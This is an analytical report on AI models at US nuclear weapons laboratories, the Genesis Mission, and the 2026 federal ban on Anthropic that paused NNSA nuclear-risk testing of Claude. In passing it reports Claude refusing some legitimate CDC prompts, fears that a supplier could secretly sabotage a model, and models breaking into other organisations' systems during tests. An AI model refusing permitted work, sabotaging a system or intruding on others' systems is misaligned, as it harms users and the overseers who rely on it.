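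Moving Venado to a classified network also cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using it. Partly for this reason, Los Alamos plans two more supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less secret science. According to ExecutiveGov's *LANL Transitions Most Production Computing to OpenCHAMI*, Mission should be fully deployed in 2027 and Vision in 2028.

### The Genesis Mission

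On 24 November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a DOE programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In his order, he compared it to the Manhattan Project. Vox described it as a $320 million initiative, but the figure had grown to $5 billion by July 2026, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of its projects, in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

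The mission also includes weapons work. In June 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a prototype flight test vehicle that its engineers developed with AI and 3D printing, faster and at lower cost than usual. Rob Leland, Sandia's first chief AI officer, wants to turn the method into a permanent programme. In his previous job, he directed work on using AI to design nuclear weapon components faster (ExecutiveGov, *Sandia Names Rob Leland Chief AI Officer*).

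Anthropic's part in the mission covers energy, biology and scientific productivity, none of which is weapons work. Its announcement does mention research "at the frontier of nuclear technology", but under energy. Anthropic offers DOE researchers Claude and a team of engineers who can build AI agents (models that take actions) and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Much of the announcement describes what Anthropic "seeks" to provide or what "potential future arrangements" might include, rather than finished contracts.

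In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), OpenAI promises $4 million of access to its coding tool for about 2,000 researchers and $3 million of support for two large research campaigns. Participating researchers can buy up to $10 million of further usage for $2.5 million, a 75 per cent discount. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Anthropic are also among the many firms investing in the Genesis Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

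The companies presumably value these credits at their own prices, so the contributions may cost them much less than $2.4 billion. They also benefit because a scientist who builds several years of work around a subsidised model will find it hard to stop using it when the subsidy ends.

In a 2025 tax and spending law, Congress added $3.885 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), of which $115 million, or about 3 per cent, was "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI". The phrase could cover testing AI models for proliferation risk, but the NNSA lists the $115 million in the weapons chapter of its budget request. Most of the other $3.77 billion is for warheads and the plants that make them. The request includes no comparable figure for testing frontier models.

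### A cloud for Restricted Data

On 30 June 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up a cloud with Amazon Web Services for Restricted Data classified as Secret. It was the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data, meaning approval for use across the agency's sites. Designers at a laboratory and engineers at a production plant can now use the same software and share files securely. The cloud will also run the NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission, though the agency didn't say which AI models it would use there.

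The announcement helps in interpreting the NNSA's tests of Claude, which had begun two years earlier in a Top Secret cloud. Restricted Data have their own access rules, so a system approved for Top Secret information isn't necessarily approved to hold them. Either the testers had some narrower approval to use Restricted Data there, or they tested Claude without Restricted Data, in which case the tests may have been less thorough than the level of classification suggests.

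The NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, spoke at an Amazon event in Washington the same day. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes him describing his job as running "the dark side" of the mission, which meant protecting the agency's assets while keeping pace with industry's best tools. He said the NNSA had been the world's leading customer for high-performance computing for thirty years because of its weapon simulations, but private investment in AI is so much larger that the government "can no longer set the pace — set the terms". He warned that an agency that builds its own separate systems will fall behind industry, and that a purchase that takes five to seven years would be out of date on delivery.

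Williams was speaking at a supplier's event, but Sandia's trouble with computer chips supports his claim. Weapon simulations need double-precision arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers without losing accuracy to rounding. AI models benefit much less from it, so chip makers have less reason to provide it. Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reports that the double-precision performance of Nvidia's new Rubin chips has declined by some measures, although Nvidia says it remains committed to scientific computing. Sandia is testing chips from an Israeli start-up as an alternative. Mission and Vision will still use the Rubin platform.

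If the laboratories keep pace by installing new models as quickly as industry releases them, their staff will have less time to test each one and learn how it fails.

### What a supplier has to provide

A company that supplies a weapons laboratory has to treat it very differently from an ordinary customer:

| | Ordinary customer | Weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | Almost anyone | Cleared staff who need the data |
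| Where it runs | Computers that the company controls or rents | A closed government network |
| Response to questions about weapon design | Refusal | An answer, if the use is approved |
| Who can monitor conversations | The company | The laboratory |
| How updates arrive | Over the internet | By physical delivery or another approved transfer |

The company first needs employees with clearances. They can discuss classified work with the laboratory but not with most of their colleagues, which weakens the company's oversight of its own product. A cleared OpenAI researcher who objected to how the laboratory was using a model might be unable to explain why to an uncleared manager. OpenAI's directors could be responsible for work that most of them aren't allowed to know about.

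The company also has to let the model's weights leave its computers. Once they are on a closed network, the company can't watch for misuse, fix a fault quickly or switch the model off. The laboratory has to guard the weights as well as its own secrets.

Reviewing uses is harder than OpenAI's promise implies. Los Alamos said in August 2025 that the national laboratories used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications", many of them presumably unclassified and on systems other than Venado. A few cleared researchers can approve a category of work on Venado, but they can't read every conversation, and a project approved for studying old plutonium might gradually turn into something else. OpenAI hasn't published its review criteria or said publicly how many uses it has rejected or whether it can overrule the laboratory.

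A company that forbids its customers to work on nuclear weapons must write an exception into its contracts with the laboratories. It must also change how the model responds, because the model has learned in training to refuse questions about nuclear weapons and may refuse a weapons physicist's legitimate question too. The company can train a separate version or give the model different instructions. OpenAI hasn't said which it did for Venado.

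Military customers have asked for such changes. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". That request came from a different department, but weapon designers have at least as much reason to want such a tool. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was also about how far a supplier may keep its own restrictions.

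### Refusing the public and supplying the state

A company can look inconsistent if it helps Los Alamos with weapon design but refuses to explain it to a student. The usual defence is that the rule depends on who is asking. Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states and groups that don't have them. The United States has had them since 1945, so a model that helps its laboratories doesn't create another nuclear power. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the country as one of five nuclear-weapon states, and Congress has authorised the laboratories to hold Restricted Data. Honeywell's subsidiary runs Sandia on the same basis, and nobody expects it to offer weapon engineering to the public.

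Lawful authority means that a company may help the laboratories, and supporters argue that it should because the work supports deterrence. Researchers at Los Alamos told Vox that as long as the country has nuclear weapons, it should make sure they work. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director of weapons, said, "We build them not to do something stupid." If an adversary doubted that the weapons worked, it might be more willing to risk a war. Better simulation also weakens the case for resuming explosive tests, an idea Trump has raised on social media, and safer components would reduce the danger of accidents.

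This defence is sound for much of the laboratories' work, but it is weaker for the design of new warheads. Checking whether an old warhead is still reliable preserves the existing deterrent, but designing new ones faster and more cheaply might encourage Russia and China to do the same. The NNSA is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once and wants to be able to make 80 plutonium cores a year by about 2030, so AI that speeds up design and production will affect more than maintenance. The treaty also obliges the five recognised states to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, which is hard to reconcile with a programme to build weapons more efficiently.

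Other governments can use the same argument. A Chinese developer could supply China's weapons laboratories on the grounds that OpenAI gives, and an American company that does this work has little standing to object. Some of the five might well have used AI companies this way anyway. But anyone who wanted an international understanding that AI companies should stay out of weapon design would now find it harder to reach one.

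AI may also weaken the expertise that the nuclear deterrent depends on. Junior scientists have traditionally learned by doing routine work for senior ones. Earl Lawrence, the chief scientist of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Vox that the laboratory must be "intentional" about training the next generation if AI takes over that work. Otherwise, the laboratory could lose the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi described and have fewer people able to notice when a simulation is wrong, even if its simulations improve.

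The supplier's commercial interest also conflicts, less visibly, with its safety role. The laboratories will value a model more if it is good at the physics and engineering that weapons require. If a company improves its general model to suit them, the public version may also get better at these subjects, and its safeguards will then have more to block. Anthropic said it would use what it learns from working with DOE to develop its AI tools. This is mostly welcome for biology and energy research, but a company working on weapons would have to keep some of what it learns separate from its general model.

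The government has a conflict of interest too. DOE wants AI companies to contribute to the Genesis Mission while the NNSA, one of its agencies, tests their models for nuclear risk. Officials who depend on a supplier may be reluctant to report that its public product is dangerous, and a company hoping for contracts may be reluctant to complain about a poor test. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but the test results are secret, so outsiders couldn't easily tell.

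Yet supplying the laboratories could make safety work easier, since both require the same clearances and secure systems. OpenAI gives the secrecy of the subject as one reason it has no nuclear threshold. But it has researchers with security clearances, and one of its models already runs on a classified network shared by the three weapons laboratories, so few companies are better placed to overcome that obstacle. The joint evaluations that OpenAI and Los Alamos have described publicly are about biology. They may have done nuclear evaluations in secret, but if they haven't, the partnership has so far helped the weapons laboratories more than it has helped OpenAI learn what its public models might reveal about nuclear weapons.

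### Companies and nuclear data

Heidy Khlaaf doubted that Anthropic's classifier had any nuclear secrets to protect, and also asked whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to such sensitive data. She was responding to Anthropic's work with the NNSA, which gave the company risk indicators and general feedback but no classified answers. Her objection applies more strongly to a supplier whose model handles the secrets themselves. Vox reported that the model on Venado has access to some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons.

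A model's access to data is different from its developer's. Los Alamos runs o3 on a closed system without an internet connection, so OpenAI doesn't receive the questions and answers the way it does from a public chatbot. The laboratory keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes outside any accessible network. OpenAI's cleared researchers may see classified information when they review uses, but they can be punished under the Atomic Energy Act for disclosing it, as Los Alamos employees can. Private contractors handled nuclear secrets even before the Act. During the Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont produced plutonium at Hanford.

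These safeguards answer the simplest version of the objection, that a company could train its public models on nuclear secrets, but they depend on careful handling. If the laboratory trains a copy of the model further on classified data, the new weights may contain Restricted Data, and OpenAI could no longer take them back to study a fault. Even without further training, reviewers learn which problems the weapons laboratories are trying to solve, and foreign intelligence services will have a new reason to recruit them.

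Amazon helps to provide a cloud that connects many sites, so a single mistake in the cloud's design could expose more than a mistake on one laboratory's computer. The NNSA says that the cloud maintains the necessary boundaries between users, but outsiders can't inspect those boundaries.

The secrecy rules limit who may read a weapon file, but they don't require the developer to show that its model is accurate or free of deliberate tampering. In nuclear safety, Khlaaf's field, engineers usually have to justify such claims before anyone relies on a system. The NNSA's Nuclear Enterprise Assurance programme tries to prevent and detect subversion of the weapons and of the tools for designing, making and testing them. Its staff are used to examining parts and human-written software, which are much easier to inspect than a model with billions of learned numbers.

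The danger grows if the laboratories let models act as well as answer questions. Mission and Vision will run AI agents alongside ordinary simulations. Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A closed network helps prevent such break-ins and keeps outsiders away from the data, but it doesn't protect the files inside from the agents. An agent that altered a simulation's input by mistake could mislead a weapon designer even if no secrets leaked.

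## The 2026 federal ban on Anthropic and its effect on nuclear safety work

In early March 2026, the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. It was carrying out an order from President Trump, who had banned the company's products across the federal government because of a contract dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The NNSA had made no public complaint about Anthropic's nuclear safety work.

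### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Since March 2025, the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

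Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address, so the word "lawful" offered too little protection. He also thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences.

The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that its policies restricted autonomous weapons, so a contract didn't need to mention either. According to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing. Anthropic said the accompanying legal language would let the military disregard them. Michael told CBS News that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

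The two sides also disagreed about what they had said to each other, and no recording or transcript has settled the matter. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States, and that Amodei had answered, in effect, that the military could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions.

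On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### The orders of February and March

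On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". About an hour later, Hegseth wrote that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from military systems and contract work. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

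As Hegseth worded it, this last ban could have ended the nuclear tests even if DOE had wanted to continue them. Amazon, which runs the Top Secret cloud where the NNSA had tested Claude, sells to the military. So does Honeywell, whose subsidiary runs the Sandia laboratory. Amodei interpreted the formal designation that followed in March much more narrowly, saying that it affected only uses of Claude directly linked to Pentagon contracts.

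Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. These terms sound close to what Anthropic had asked for, which suggests that the exact wording, or the quarrel itself, mattered a good deal. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater".

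### What happened to the nuclear work

*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Documents in the court record show that the NNSA went further internally, telling its teams to "pause work" it funded wherever they were using an Anthropic model, and that it sent stop-work orders to Anthropic. A stop-work order normally suspends work under an existing federal contract without ending the contract, so the NNSA evidently had at least one with Anthropic.

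In her ruling, Lin doesn't name the projects the NNSA stopped. But red-teaming Claude requires running it, and the part of the instruction she quoted contained no exception for safety tests. If the tests were under way in early March, they almost certainly stopped.

Anthropic runs the nuclear classifier on its own computers, so it could keep using it without a federal agency's permission. But it needed the NNSA to revise the risk indicators and to check the labels on new test conversations. If that work stopped for long, the classifier would be relying on increasingly outdated risk indicators.

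Scientists at DOE's laboratories also used Claude for ordinary research. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* listed Livermore, where Claude was available across the laboratory, and Lawrence Berkeley, which does civilian science. The day after Trump's announcement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear plants, refused a request to authorise a Claude model.

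| Work | What it depends on | Early March 2026 | After the injunction of 26 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by the NNSA | NNSA staff running Claude on a government system | Almost certainly paused, if under way | No public information |
| The classifier on users' conversations | Anthropic's own computers and staff | No reason to stop | No sign that it stopped |
| NNSA help in revising the classifier | NNSA staff and an agreement with Anthropic | Probably paused, if under way | No public information |
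| Laboratory scientists' use of Claude | DOE contracts and approvals | Under review, with some work paused | No public information |

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's order while the case continued. It restored the situation as it was before 27 February, so the NNSA could lift its stop-work orders. But agencies could still take any lawful action that had been open to them before that date, and the NNSA could still have ended its work with Anthropic for other reasons.

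It is unknown whether the NNSA started testing again. Neither the agency nor Anthropic appears to have announced it, and Lin's August ruling doesn't mention it. Some other agencies did start using Claude again. Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* reports that the Federal Communications Commission cancelled a small trial of Claude on 11 March and recreated it in July with a contract worth one dollar. That makes it more plausible that the NNSA resumed too, but classified tests are much harder to restart than a trial of an office tool, because someone has to move each new model into a secure system.

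The interruption lasted at least about three and a half weeks, most of the 30 days that Biden's 2024 memorandum, then still in force, gave DOE to complete its first evaluations of a new model. Anthropic announced its powerful Mythos model on 7 April, less than two weeks after the injunction. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, but no public account of those briefings mentions testing the model for nuclear risks.

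### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon made its designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in a different court for each. Lin heard the case about section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems, together with the challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case about section 4713 of Title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

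On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do either. She also noted that Michael had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat in a memorandum, then emailed Amodei two days later, on 4 March, to say they were "very close" to a deal. She struck down the designation under section 3252 and found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors' other dealings with the company.

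Lin also ruled that DOE and seven other civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they carried out Trump's order. She did not count DOE among the agencies that had taken only interim steps, although the NNSA had used the words "pause" and "stop-work".

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April, it refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not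 for its views on AI policy. The two courts therefore disagreed about the government's motive as well as the meaning of two differently worded statutes.

| Government measure | What it did | Position on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Ended federal use of Anthropic's products | Lin has barred the agencies in the case from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Cut off military contractors from Anthropic | Struck down |
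| Designation under section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's national security systems | Struck down |
| Designation under section 4713 | Excludes Claude from Pentagon systems and contract work | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. It argued that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign suppliers into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in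 three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon has told MeriTalk that it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

The surviving designation doesn't directly stop the NNSA from testing Claude, because the NNSA is part of DOE. But the government could extend an exclusion under this law to civilian agencies after an interagency review, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). The designation could also affect laboratories that do work for the Pentagon. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating the designation as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses of Claude. A laboratory might find it simpler to avoid Claude than to prove it has kept Claude out of its Pentagon work.

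### When a safeguard counts as a risk

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also matters for nuclear safeguards. The majority was troubled that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits by training them into the model, so that a defence system might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. It also noted that Claude had refused some requests from government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

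One such problem arose in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the staff's prompts. The subject of those prompts is not in the published record, but a public health agency would naturally ask about dangerous diseases, and Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons might well block such questions. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, but the government still cited the episode in court.

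If Claude refused a Livermore physicist's question during an urgent assessment of the nuclear stockpile, an official could describe the refusal as a supplier's restriction that made a national security system unreliable. Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a good reason for the safeguard might not be a defence.

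This is a risk of the ruling, not something the judges decided. Their case involved a model for military use and a company that had refused a contract term. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that safeguards on a public chatbot could justify a designation. A developer can also reduce the risk by giving cleared users a separate version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

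### The June order and the NSA

In June 2026, the administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest and most powerful models for its customers, PBS reported. Anthropic said the government had cited unspecified national security concerns. Nextgov, a news site on government technology, called the measure an export control order. It came four months after officials had punished Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with Claude. Later in June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in Nextgov's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA had lost access to one of the new models. The Congressional Research Service connects the suspension with cyber capabilities, and no public account mentions nuclear weapons. Still, the episode shows that the government can make a developer withdraw a model without any partnership. To use that power sensibly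 against a nuclear danger, officials would first need tests that show which models pose one.

The NSA's experience also shows how unevenly the ban worked. The agency is part of the Defense Department, yet the White House chief of staff personally approved a plan for Anthropic to keep supplying it, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The NSA didn't have enough new chips to run rival models on its classified networks, but Mythos could run on older ones. The draft contract reportedly barred using the model on Americans' data and left out the phrase "any lawful use". The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for agreements with other companies.

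So officials made an exception, and accepted a supplier's condition, when they badly needed the product. Nobody relies on the NNSA's nuclear-risk tests of AI models in the same way for their daily work. Intelligence analysts notice at once when a tool disappears, but if the NNSA stops testing a model, the public loses a protection whose results it never saw.

### Whether suppliers should set terms

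The government mainly argued that a private company shouldn't decide how the military uses a lawful tool. A senior Pentagon official told CBS News that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer wrote the statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

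This argument has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. If each supplier added its own conditions, commanders would have to track different rules for different tools, and in an emergency they couldn't wait for a company's lawyers. A contract can also be unclear when a quick decision is needed. The D.C. Circuit cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's restrictions applied to a military operation overseas, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

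The argument best supports buying from another supplier. Anthropic accepted that, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. The argument is weaker support for banning the company from agencies that didn't object to its terms, since Anthropic's two restrictions didn't limit anything the NNSA was doing.

The Pentagon's remaining technical concern was that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of Claude, which gave the government a reason to test Claude more and have its own experts examine each new model closely. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during an operation. The government turned to the risk of future sabotage after Anthropic presented evidence that it couldn't reach a model once the military had installed it. The NNSA's tests are among the few in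 which officials question Claude on a closed system without the company watching, though they aren't designed to find sabotage.

The Pentagon's principle, if DOE adopted it, would also affect OpenAI, which has promised that its cleared researchers will review uses of its model at Los Alamos. Their review would have little point unless they could object to a use, and the ability to object would give a supplier some influence over lawful government work.

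### A partnership that rests on one relationship

The NNSA and Anthropic worked together voluntarily, so they could begin quickly without waiting for a law, but nothing protected the tests when the company and the government came into conflict over another issue. Trump's order covered "all use" of Anthropic's technology and made no exception for testing whether it was dangerous. Biden's memorandum still required DOE to test frontier models for nuclear risk. Both presidential instructions applied to the department for a few weeks, and the NNSA followed Trump's, which was newer.

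The ban had a perverse effect in the short term. The government specialists best able to judge whether Claude would help someone else get a nuclear weapon were among the people told to stop using it, while Claude remained available to the public throughout, including for questions about nuclear weapons. The military could also keep using Claude during the phase-out, and two people familiar with the matter told CBS News that it did so in strikes on Iran that began the day after Trump's order.

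Anthropic is the only developer publicly known to have put its models through the NNSA's tests, so the government's dispute with the company may have interrupted all publicly known testing of this kind. The ban may also have affected biological testing. Some Commerce Department offices removed Anthropic's products in early March, and the department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests Claude for biological risks. It is unclear from Lin's ruling whether the centre was one of those offices.

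There is no sign that Anthropic broke off the arrangement either. It kept briefing officials about Mythos and gave some agencies access. No law would have forced it to hand over its next model for secret tests, and a company under attack from the president might reasonably have refused.

Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared the government would treat them as it had treated Anthropic, without any findings or process. A company deciding whether to work with the NNSA now has to consider that closer ties give the government more contracts to cancel, and that a problem it reports and fixes may later be used as evidence against it. Anthropic's work with the NNSA was well known by February 2026, but any goodwill it earned did not protect the company.

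The government could make the tests harder to interrupt without conceding anything on military contracts. If the February order had contained the exception for "test and evaluation arrangements" that Trump included in his June memorandum, the NNSA could have continued testing. Officials could also write a testing agreement separate from any purchase, so that cancelling one leaves the other in force. A statutory duty to test, like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would go further, because neither a president's social media post nor a company's change of mind could suspend it. It would also make testing compulsory for developers that have never volunteered, a much larger change than protecting the NNSA's existing arrangement.
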